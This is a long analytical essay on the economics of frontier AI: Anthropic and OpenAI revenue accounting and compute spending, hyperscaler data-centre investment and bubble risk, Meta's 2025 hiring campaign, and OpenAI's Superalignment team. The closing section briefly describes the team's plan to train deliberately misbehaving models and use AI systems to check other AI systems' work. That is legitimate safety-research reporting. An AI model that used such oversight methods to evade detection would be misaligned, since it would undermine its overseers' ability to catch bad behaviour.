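The $81 billion is the run rate on 31 October. As Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, Anthropic calculates this rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription fees. Its actual revenue for July to September was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. One strong month can push the run rate well above that, and Anthropic cautions in the filing that holidays can affect the rate and that it may include fees from customers who turn out to have broken its rules. Anthropic estimates that such customers brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue, according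 to Sacra.

OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, so the arithmetic is nearly the same. The important difference is how the two developers count sales through cloud companies, which resell both developers' models. If a business buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the reseller's share, about $16 on average, as a marketing cost. If the business spends $100 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI counts only the $20 that Microsoft passes on. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, because Anthropic regards itself as the main seller and OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main seller on Azure.

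Reuters reported that about half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners. If that share still holds, subtracting the partners' fees would lower its run rate by about 8 percent, from $81 billion to about $75 billion.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to restate on Anthropic's accounting basis. OpenAI had first led investors to expect a September figure of nearly $70 billion, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the $20 billion gap came mainly from an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic. Business Today (2026) adds that investors had applied a 70 percent growth rate to an August figure of $40 billion, so the gap does not reflect the accounting difference alone.

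### How much computing power goes to research

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. From the prospectus, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) works out how that money divided:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
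| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Training, research and internal use took about two-thirds of compute spending in 2026, up from about half in 2025. This category received about $4.7 billion, or 71 percent, of the $6.6 billion increase. It includes staff using Claude for their own work and a small share for safety research, so not all of it is capabilities research.

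OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its audited accounts, as reported by TechSpot, show that research and development spending, which includes salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, while the direct cost of providing its products rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

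OpenAI may be shifting its compute spending back towards research. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Sacra reports a projected inference cost of $14.1 billion, which would leave about 72 percent for research. But OpenAI's revenue more than doubled during the year, so the inference projection may be too low.

Only a minority of research compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and about 10 percent of that went to final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research.

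Serving customers can also make research cheaper, because a company that rents enough chips for its busiest hours can use some of them for research at quieter times at little extra cost. In October 2025, Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that most of these chips served users, and that Anthropic trained models on some of them in the evening and paused the training during the day.

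### Who paid for the research

In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and took in $4.6 billion, so investors paid for much of its research. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion on compute, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so customers had started to pay for the research. OpenAI had not reached that point in 2025, when its research and development spending exceeded its revenue of about $13 billion.

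Anthropic buys most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of what it used in early 2026 at a time when its revenue was a small fraction of what it later became. It placed those orders because it expected sales, so its 2026 sales did not necessarily cause its 2026 research. High demand then raised the revenue it earned from each dollar of compute from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

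The effect of the 2026 sales should therefore appear in the contracts Anthropic signed that year. Its minimum purchase commitments, not counting leased equipment, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. By November its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, or about 11 times its run-rate revenue, with roughly half due before 2031.

Anthropic's leaders had previously sounded cautious about spending. In December 2025 Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because revenue made money and data centres lost it. Anthropic's spending commitments grew so quickly after its sales took off that rising sales are the most likely cause, though better models and competition for scarce chips probably contributed too.

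OpenAI's experience suggests that sales were not the only cause of the build-out. Between the start of the year and the autumn, Anthropic's run rate rose ninefold and OpenAI's rose two and a half times. Their growth in compute spending differed much less. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The gap in compute growth may widen in 2027 and 2028, when Anthropic's newer contracts begin, but OpenAI had also secured very large sums from investors willing to wait for sales.

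### Spending on data centres

Most of the two developers' computing power belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, and to smaller cloud firms. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta account for most of the capital expenditure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how much the four said they would spend in 2026:

| Forecast for 2026 | In January | In October | Increase, using midpoints |
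|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | about 21% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 12% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |
| All four | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | about 13% |

The companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In July, Microsoft had forecast spending of $175 billion, but it lowered the figure because suppliers delivered capacity late. None of the companies expected to spend less in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their total will probably reach a trillion dollars. Analysts expect a slightly larger group, which includes the software company Oracle, to reach the same total. According to a Barron's analysis that Mint (2026) republished, those analysts had raised their forecasts for 2027 by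 an average of 183 percent, compared with a usual revision of 33 percent.

Hyperscalers' capital expenditure fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Nvidia's sales of AI chips more than quadrupled in 2023, so the large companies seem to have paid for their first AI chips partly by cutting other spending. Their total spending then rose to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion.

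Hyperscalers' spending has grown by about 70 percent a year since the spring of 2023. Continuing that trend from $416 billion in 2025 would give about $707 billion for 2026, and the actual total is only about 10 percent higher. The sudden jump in coding revenue in early 2026 may explain that 10 percent, but it cannot explain the rest, which was in line with the earlier trend. However, the trend is a poor estimate of what spending would have been without successful AI products, because the companies were building for customers that ChatGPT had led them to expect.

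### Comparing sales with spending

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $131 billion, which is about 18 percent of $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' October spending forecasts. Under the different accounting choices above, the share ranges from 17 percent, if Anthropic's partner fees are excluded, to 21 percent, if OpenAI's run rate is $70 billion. On this simple measure, more than four-fifths of the spending depends on something other than the two leading developers' current sales.

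Data centres also serve customers other than the leading AI developers. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest runs smaller companies' models, selects the posts and advertisements people see on social media, and supports work in fields such as biology. Meta can therefore earn money from its chips without selling a chatbot. Some of Amazon's capital expenditure is unrelated to AI.

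The ratio also overstates how much of the developers' revenue reaches data centre owners, who receive only what developers spend on compute. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and OpenAI about $50 billion. The total of about $90 billion is 12 percent of $730 billion, and some of it goes to other suppliers, such as Oracle and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

On the other hand, it is misleading to compare one year's sales with the whole price of equipment that lasts for many years. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its recent infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35 percent into data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the same split applied to all $730 billion, and buildings lasted 20 years, the yearly cost would be:

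- servers: $475 billion ÷ 6 = $79 billion
- buildings: $255 billion ÷ 20 = $13 billion

The total is about $92 billion a year, almost the same as the two developers' compute bills, but it covers only a single year's spending. Adding $416 billion for 2025 and $1 trillion for 2027 on the same assumptions raises the yearly cost to about $270 billion, before electricity, staff or interest. For the spending to pay off, revenue from AI and from everything else that runs on these machines has to keep growing quickly for several years.

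OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye point out that growth may already have slowed during 2026, since the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

Several of the companies that sell computing power to AI developers also own shares in them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell Claude and offer rival models. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026. When a developer spends a supplier's investment on that supplier's products, it is hard to know how much demand would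 exist without the investment.

In 2025 OpenAI paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, including $10.6 billion for research and development, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's entire revenue that year was about $13 billion, so even if it had all gone to Microsoft, OpenAI would have needed another $4 billion. Investors' money therefore funded part of the apparent demand for Microsoft's cloud.

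The same worry is weaker for Anthropic. According to the filing that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held all but about $9 billion of it. Anthropic had spent far more than $9 billion on computing, so most of what it paid Amazon and Google must have come from Claude customers.

Suppliers can also help without investing anything up front. In November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how others lent nearly all of that amount.

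Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and it has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the debt with Broadcom's protection pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, that difference would cost Anthropic up to $660 million a year, though the rates differ partly because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

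Five data centre projects for Anthropic raised another $15.2 billion in a similar way. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay.

Much of this borrowing took place before Anthropic's sales surged, so a supplier's promise can partly replace a sales record and let a developer obtain computing power earlier than its own customers would justify. Broadcom and Google profit when developers use more of these chips, so they have good reason to accept the risk. They would lose money if the developer's customers left, and lenders might then discover that many separate loans depended on the same few companies.

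### The bubble argument

People who think AI investment has become a bubble argue that companies are building data centres for customers who may never arrive, and that the companies can no longer pay for them out of their own income. Epoch AI's figures support the second claim. It compared five hyperscalers' cash capital expenditure with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses produce before investment. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent. On those trends, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

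Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) of $62 billion over the previous 12 months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. By October, Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon had sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

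Anthropic's finances add to the worry. At the end of September, it had $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, but its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Most customers pay by use and can reduce their spending or switch to a competitor at short notice. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

Investors were uneasy for most of the second half of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent in July, the day after it raised its spending plans. Nvidia, Oracle and other companies that depend on AI spending lost value in October when OpenAI's run rate turned out to be $50 billion rather than $70 billion. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion when the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion.

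Anthropic's November filing gave doubters more evidence. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second. The company returned to an operating loss, and its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic also told investors that its growth would slow, possibly sharply.

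The best reply to fears of a glut is that customers are paying for AI and want more computing power than they can get. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor and former chief economist of the US market regulator, told Barron's that the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI showed people's willingness to pay, and that data centres already under way carried roughly the ordinary risk of owning shares. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May, whereas a glut would have pushed it down. Anthropic's purchase of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter hurt profits, but it also suggests a chip shortage.

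By Anthropic's measure, its existing customers were paying about nine times as much in the autumn of 2026 as they had a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over a year, up from about 950. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the company's cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 as businesses moved AI from trials into everyday work. The hyperscalers were short of cash but remained profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over its working life.

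Both sides can be right about different periods. There is good evidence that customers want today's capacity, but that is only weak evidence that they will want five or ten times as much by 2030, the level of demand on which the contracts are based. A ninefold increase in spending by existing customers also tends to happen only once, when a company first gives a tool to its whole staff. To keep revenue growing, developers need either many new customers or models that can take over new kinds of work. The case for the data centres therefore depends partly on continued progress in capabilities research, which the data centres are meant to make possible.

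### What a fall in sales would do to research

A sudden fall in sales might not reduce capabilities research at first, and could even increase it for a while. Developers have already agreed to pay for most of their chips whether they use them or not, so chips that customers stop using become available for research. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that about 80 percent of an earlier $518 billion total had to be paid regardless of use.

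Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. If demand for Claude dropped by half, about 13 percent of the company's compute would become available. Research and internal use would then rise from 66 to about 79 percent of the total, an increase of a fifth, without additional chips.

If Anthropic's revenue fell to half its third-quarter pace, its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover its losses for about 21 months, and the proceeds of its November share sale would add more than half a year. Revenue would be about $34 billion a year. Compute commitments due in the first year come to $70 billion, and other cash costs are about $19 billion a year, so the company would lose about $55 billion. In the second year, commitments would average about $116 billion and the loss would exceed $100 billion.

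This is a rough calculation, and Anthropic would act before its money ran out. It could cancel some contracts early. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full size, is the easiest to leave because either side can end it on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. Most of the large contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom do not allow this.

A fall in sales would probably affect OpenAI sooner, because its plans depend more on new investment. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the company expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030. Disappointing sales would make it harder to persuade investors to cover that gap, and investors could refuse long before customers left.

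If only one developer lost sales, its customers would probably go to a competitor, and much of the money for research would go with them. Total research would shrink noticeably only if customers across the industry spent less, and data centre owners would then order fewer chips. Even so, the world's stock of computing power would keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that this stock had tripled during the year, so about 13 million were new. Chips also give about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year. The table shows how the stock would have grown if yearly spending had stayed at its 2025 level and no chips had worn out.

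| Year | New chips (millions of H100 equivalents) | Total at year's end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 200% |
| 2026 | 17 | 37 | 87% |
| 2027 | 23 | 60 | 60% |
| 2028 | 29 | 89 | 49% |

Research would slow, because developers have relied on roughly fourfold annual growth in their own compute, but it would not stop. The leading developers could also take a larger share of total compute for a few years by renting chips that other companies no longer wanted, probably at lower prices.

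John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, describes investment manias that leave something valuable behind as "useful bubbles". The 19th-century railway boom and the dot-com boom ruined many investors but left railways and communications networks that others used for decades. AI data centres would be less durable. Their buildings and power connections might last as long, but Alphabet expects to replace its servers after six years, and servers and networking equipment account for about two-thirds of its spending. Cheap computing power after a crash would help researchers for a few years, but then someone would have to pay for new chips.

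## Meta's hiring campaign of 2025: talent and new competitors

AI developers need data centres and people who know how to train good models in them. In the spring of 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, but its new model was disappointing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out to hire the people who had built his rivals' models, and some of them received offers worth $100 million.

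### Why Meta started hiring

Meta had run an AI laboratory since 2013, before its rivals' commercial success, but that success made falling behind more alarming. It had released its Llama language models since 2023, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, performed worse than expected. Critics accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores for it. According to Fortune (2025), Meta repeatedly delayed the largest version. Meta also had no reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba did. Most of the researchers who built the first Llama had left, including two who co-founded the French company Mistral.

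Meta first tried reorganising its AI staff. In May 2025 it split them into a product team and a team for longer-term model development, hoping to speed up releases, as Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Zuckerberg also tried and failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the search company Perplexity. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, in a deal that brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta. On 30 June Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

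Google had changed course in 2022 because a rival's chatbot was suddenly popular. Meta's motives were more mixed. Its own assistant already had more than a billion monthly users because it was built into apps people already used, and DeepSeek's models worried competitors more than its sales did. Rivals' success gave Meta a reason to spend more, but it didn't need income from AI to pay for catching up. The money came from advertising, which brought in 97.8 percent of Meta's revenue in 2023, according to *Meta dévoile deux nouveaux modèles IA de pointe*.

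### The pay packages

In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his employees bonuses of $100 million, according to Reuters (2025). A Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished gave the same figure for some offers, but as total compensation. A company pays a signing bonus at the start, while total compensation can arrive over many years and depend on results. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* supports the Journal's description. It lists a signing bonus, a salary and Meta shares, which were usually tied to performance and could take more than four years to vest.

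Altman also had a reason to make the offers sound mercenary, because he was trying to keep his staff. He told them that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to Semafor.

The largest reported offer, worth up to $1.5 billion, went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. He declined it but later joined Meta. Matt Deitke, a researcher in his early twenties, reportedly turned down $125 million and accepted $250 million. Ruoming Pang, who had led the development of Apple's AI models, reportedly got more than $200 million but left for OpenAI after seven months. If his package had been all stock, vesting evenly over four years, he would have kept about $29 million.

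### Where the recruits came from and who left

The table combines eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, which counted the first 11 recruits, with the Journal's later figures.

| Former employer | First 11 recruits, June 2025 | All recruits by mid-August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | more than 20 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 2 | at least 13 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 |
| Apple | 0 | 3 |
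| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 0 | 3 |
| Others | 1 | the remainder |
| Total | 11 | more than 50 |

Meta froze hiring in its AI division in August. Two months later it cut about 600 of the division's roughly 3,000 jobs, more than ten times the number of its new recruits. The campaign therefore changed who did AI research at Meta without making the division bigger.

Some recruits left within weeks, including Ethan Knight, who went to OpenAI. Avi Verma also returned to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) says he spent less than a month at Meta, but Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) says he backed out before joining. A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that it was normal for some people to stay in their old jobs after intense recruiting. Longer-serving staff left too, including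 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had criticised Wang's lack of research experience. Tulloch resigned in September 2026. According to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026), he had waited to leave until Meta launched its new assistant.

Meta also kept hiring. Luke Metz joined in August 2026, after leaving OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returning to OpenAI earlier in 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

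Large companies were bidding for AI researchers before Meta's 2025 campaign, although the newsletter Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* credits Meta with firing "the starting pistol" in the talent race. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, from his start-up Character.AI. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies* (2026).

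### What Meta had to show by late 2026

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis tested it early and independently, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed it behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, only two Anthropic models scored higher than the best version of Muse Spark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

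In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta trained both at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Meta had gone from an embarrassing release to near the top in about 18 months.

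The world therefore had one more frontier developer, and a slowdown needs the agreement of every leading company. Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown in October 2026, arguing that each laboratory could make its systems safer while improving its products. In November, however, Meta backed an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

### Moving researchers between companies

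When researchers change employers, total capabilities research grows only if they get more done in the new job. Extra compute could help them do that. Suppose a company's research output is the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its units of compute. Company A has 100 researchers and 100 units, so it produces 100. Company B has 25 researchers, and 20 of A's researchers move to B.

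| Compute at company B | Total output before | Total output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 100 + 50 = 150 | 89 + 67 = 156 | up about 4% |
| 25 units | 100 + 25 = 125 | 89 + 34 = 123 | down about 2% |

Zuckerberg told his staff that Meta's business could support "significantly more compute than smaller labs", which puts Meta closer to the first row. But even in that row, the gain is small considering that a fifth of A's researchers moved. The calculation also counts both companies' output in full, although competitors who keep their findings secret repeat some of each other's work.

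Hiring researchers from other companies has a clearer effect on the spread of methods. According to Zuckerberg's memo, eight of the first 11 recruits had helped build reasoning models at OpenAI or Google. Meta had no reasoning model at the time, and it released one, Muse Spark, nine months later.

Recruits cannot legally take a former employer's code, but they remember which approaches failed. That knowledge is valuable because final training runs use only a small part of research compute, and experiments use much of the rest. A recruit who can rule out half of the planned experiments saves Meta far more than one training run costs.

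When an employee moves to a competitor, the old employer keeps its knowledge, so a method known to one company becomes known to two. This helps the company that was behind catch up. The leader may then move faster in response, though it is harder to find evidence of that. In October 2026, Meta shared some of the benefit with outside developers by releasing Muse Spark Open, a model they can download and adapt, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

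### Whether higher pay brought in more people

Meta's offers raised pay for researchers who stayed with their employers. OpenAI reportedly promised million-dollar retention bonuses to more than 1,000 researchers and engineers, according to People Matters. That would come to over $1 billion without adding any researchers. Observer cites a Wall Street Journal figure of about $1.5 million a year in salary and shares for the average OpenAI employee.

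Higher pay adds to capabilities research when it persuades people to enter the field, which takes time. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2025 because of the headlines would finish in 2030. Experienced engineers can switch from other kinds of software sooner. Companies that lose staff to Meta have to replace them. If OpenAI replaces a researcher who left for Meta with one from Google, and Google then hires a physicist who has never worked on AI, Meta's offer has indirectly added one person to the field.

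International data show little sign of a rush. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. Pay was rising steeply at the time, so visas, politics or better opportunities elsewhere must have outweighed it for many people. The figures do not count Americans who switched to AI from other work.

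Universities are the other main source of new staff. Blasting News' *Guerra di talenti nei laboratori AI* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found a growing flow of researchers from universities to companies. It also cites research that found prominent academics who moved gradually published less and were cited less. These people add to companies' capabilities research, partly because companies have more compute, but universities lose teachers for the next generation and other researchers have fewer published results to build on.

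According to Stanford, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, while universities produced one on their own and five with companies. The list includes models that advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. Its compilers choose the models by hand, so it is not exhaustive. Industry's share had been growing for a decade, so Meta's campaign cannot be the main cause of industry's dominance. Meta had three models on the 2025 list and OpenAI had 19.

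### New companies

A start-up can add to capabilities research more directly, because its founders raise money that investors might not have given to their old employer. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion within months of its launch in 2025 and grew to about 130 employees. LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world. Its work also widens the range of research, which Fletcher and Khan feared ChatGPT's success had narrowed.

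Meta's campaign did little to create most of these companies, since Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all existed before it began. It is most likely to have contributed to the founding of LeCun's company, since he left after Zuckerberg had put someone he criticised in charge.

The campaign also weakened some start-ups. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* reports that Meta hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, although the start-up had recruited its chief technology officer from Meta. Large companies have increasingly hired a start-up's leaders without buying the whole firm, which can leave the remaining staff without the people investors were backing. But these deals also make founding a company more attractive, since a founder whose product fails may still receive a fortune from Google or Meta. The number of start-ups could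 rise or fall as a result, and a few famous cases are not enough evidence to tell which.

### Safety researchers

Meta's campaign did not target safety researchers. In his memo, Zuckerberg mentioned safety work for none of the 11 recruits. Most of the known moves by safety researchers were to Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team, whose leader, Jan Leike, had also come from OpenAI. These moves redistribute safety researchers among companies, as Meta's hiring did with capabilities researchers.

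In June 2026 Meta hired Virtue AI's co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and some of their staff as a safety team. Their start-up built tools that search AI systems for weaknesses and block dangerous behaviour. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) linked the hires to growing concern about safety and Meta's wish to secure its AI agents. Four months later Meta let the whole team go. Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026) reported that a spokesperson blamed clashing work styles and said the division remained focused on safety.

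Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards agency, so Meta's offer took safety specialists away from work that served several organisations. This probably reduced total safety work for a few months.

High pay for capabilities work could draw people away from safety research or into it. Training a large model and examining one for dangerous behaviour require similar skills, so when capabilities pay rises, safety researchers give up more pay by working at a university, a charity or a regulator. Safety staff at frontier developers can use rival offers to get raises, which makes safety a more attractive career there. Safety research will therefore probably move into the companies it is supposed to check, whether or not the total amount of it grows.

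### People or computing power

Llama 4 is good evidence that computing power was not enough, since Meta had a great deal of it and still produced a weak model. A year later, with new people in charge, Meta had a strong one, Muse Spark. Noqta (2026) reports that Muse Spark needed about a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, which would suggest better methods, although the claim may refer only to the compute needed to match Maverick's abilities.

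But Meta was also buying chips much faster. Its capital expenditure rose from $28 billion in 2023 to a planned $64–72 billion in 2025, and its forecast for 2026 was about twice that. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts Meta's three-year spending plan for the United States at more than $600 billion. Meta added people and computing power at the same time, so its results cannot show which mattered more.

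Meta's spending on data centres helps explain the pay. If all 50 recruits had received $100 million over four years, they would have cost Meta $1.25 billion a year, about what it planned to spend on data centres each week in 2025. Making the company's new computing power 2 percent more productive would have covered that cost. As long as companies keep buying chips on this scale, it makes sense for them to bid this much for the same few people, even if the bidding does little to increase how many people can do the work.

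## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the share of research spent on safety

In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety project. Ten months later it broke up the team at the centre of that project, and one of the team's two leaders complained that the company was putting products ahead of safety. The case supports the view that commercial success crowds out safety research. But published safety research grew much faster than the rest of AI research in the same years, so judging that view requires knowing whether OpenAI was typical and what publication counts can measure.

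### The promise

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the Superalignment team had four years to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI expected RLHF to fail once models did work that people could no longer judge. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use huge amounts of compute to do far more research than people could. Other AI systems would help check the system's work. The team would also deliberately train badly behaved models to see whether its tests caught them.

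The team's plan depended on compute, and OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it over four years. This fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. OpenAI's compute grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 amount was about 2 percent of what the company had two years later, though the share would be higher if "secured" included chips on order. The project's share would therefore have shrunk even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full.

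OpenAI also promised the compute to superintelligence alignment rather than to the Superalignment team, and it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count other teams' work towards the 20 percent.

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it never got close to 20 percent. The team received far less through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. It could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One person said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

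OpenAI had not told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could mean 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, the project's share of OpenAI's 2025 compute would have been about 0.5 percent. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, but that month it dissolved the team that was supposed to use the compute.

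Kahn's sources were anonymous, and he reports no figure for what the team did receive. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

The dispute over Sam Altman's firing may also have contributed to the team's shortage of compute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman, then reinstated him within a week, after the staff rebelled. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after that. Sutskever, the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share, never returned to work. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would make a general scarcity of chips a better explanation than the dispute.

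### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. Others had already left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). On 17 May, Leike explained his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The same day, Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. About 25 people remained on the team.

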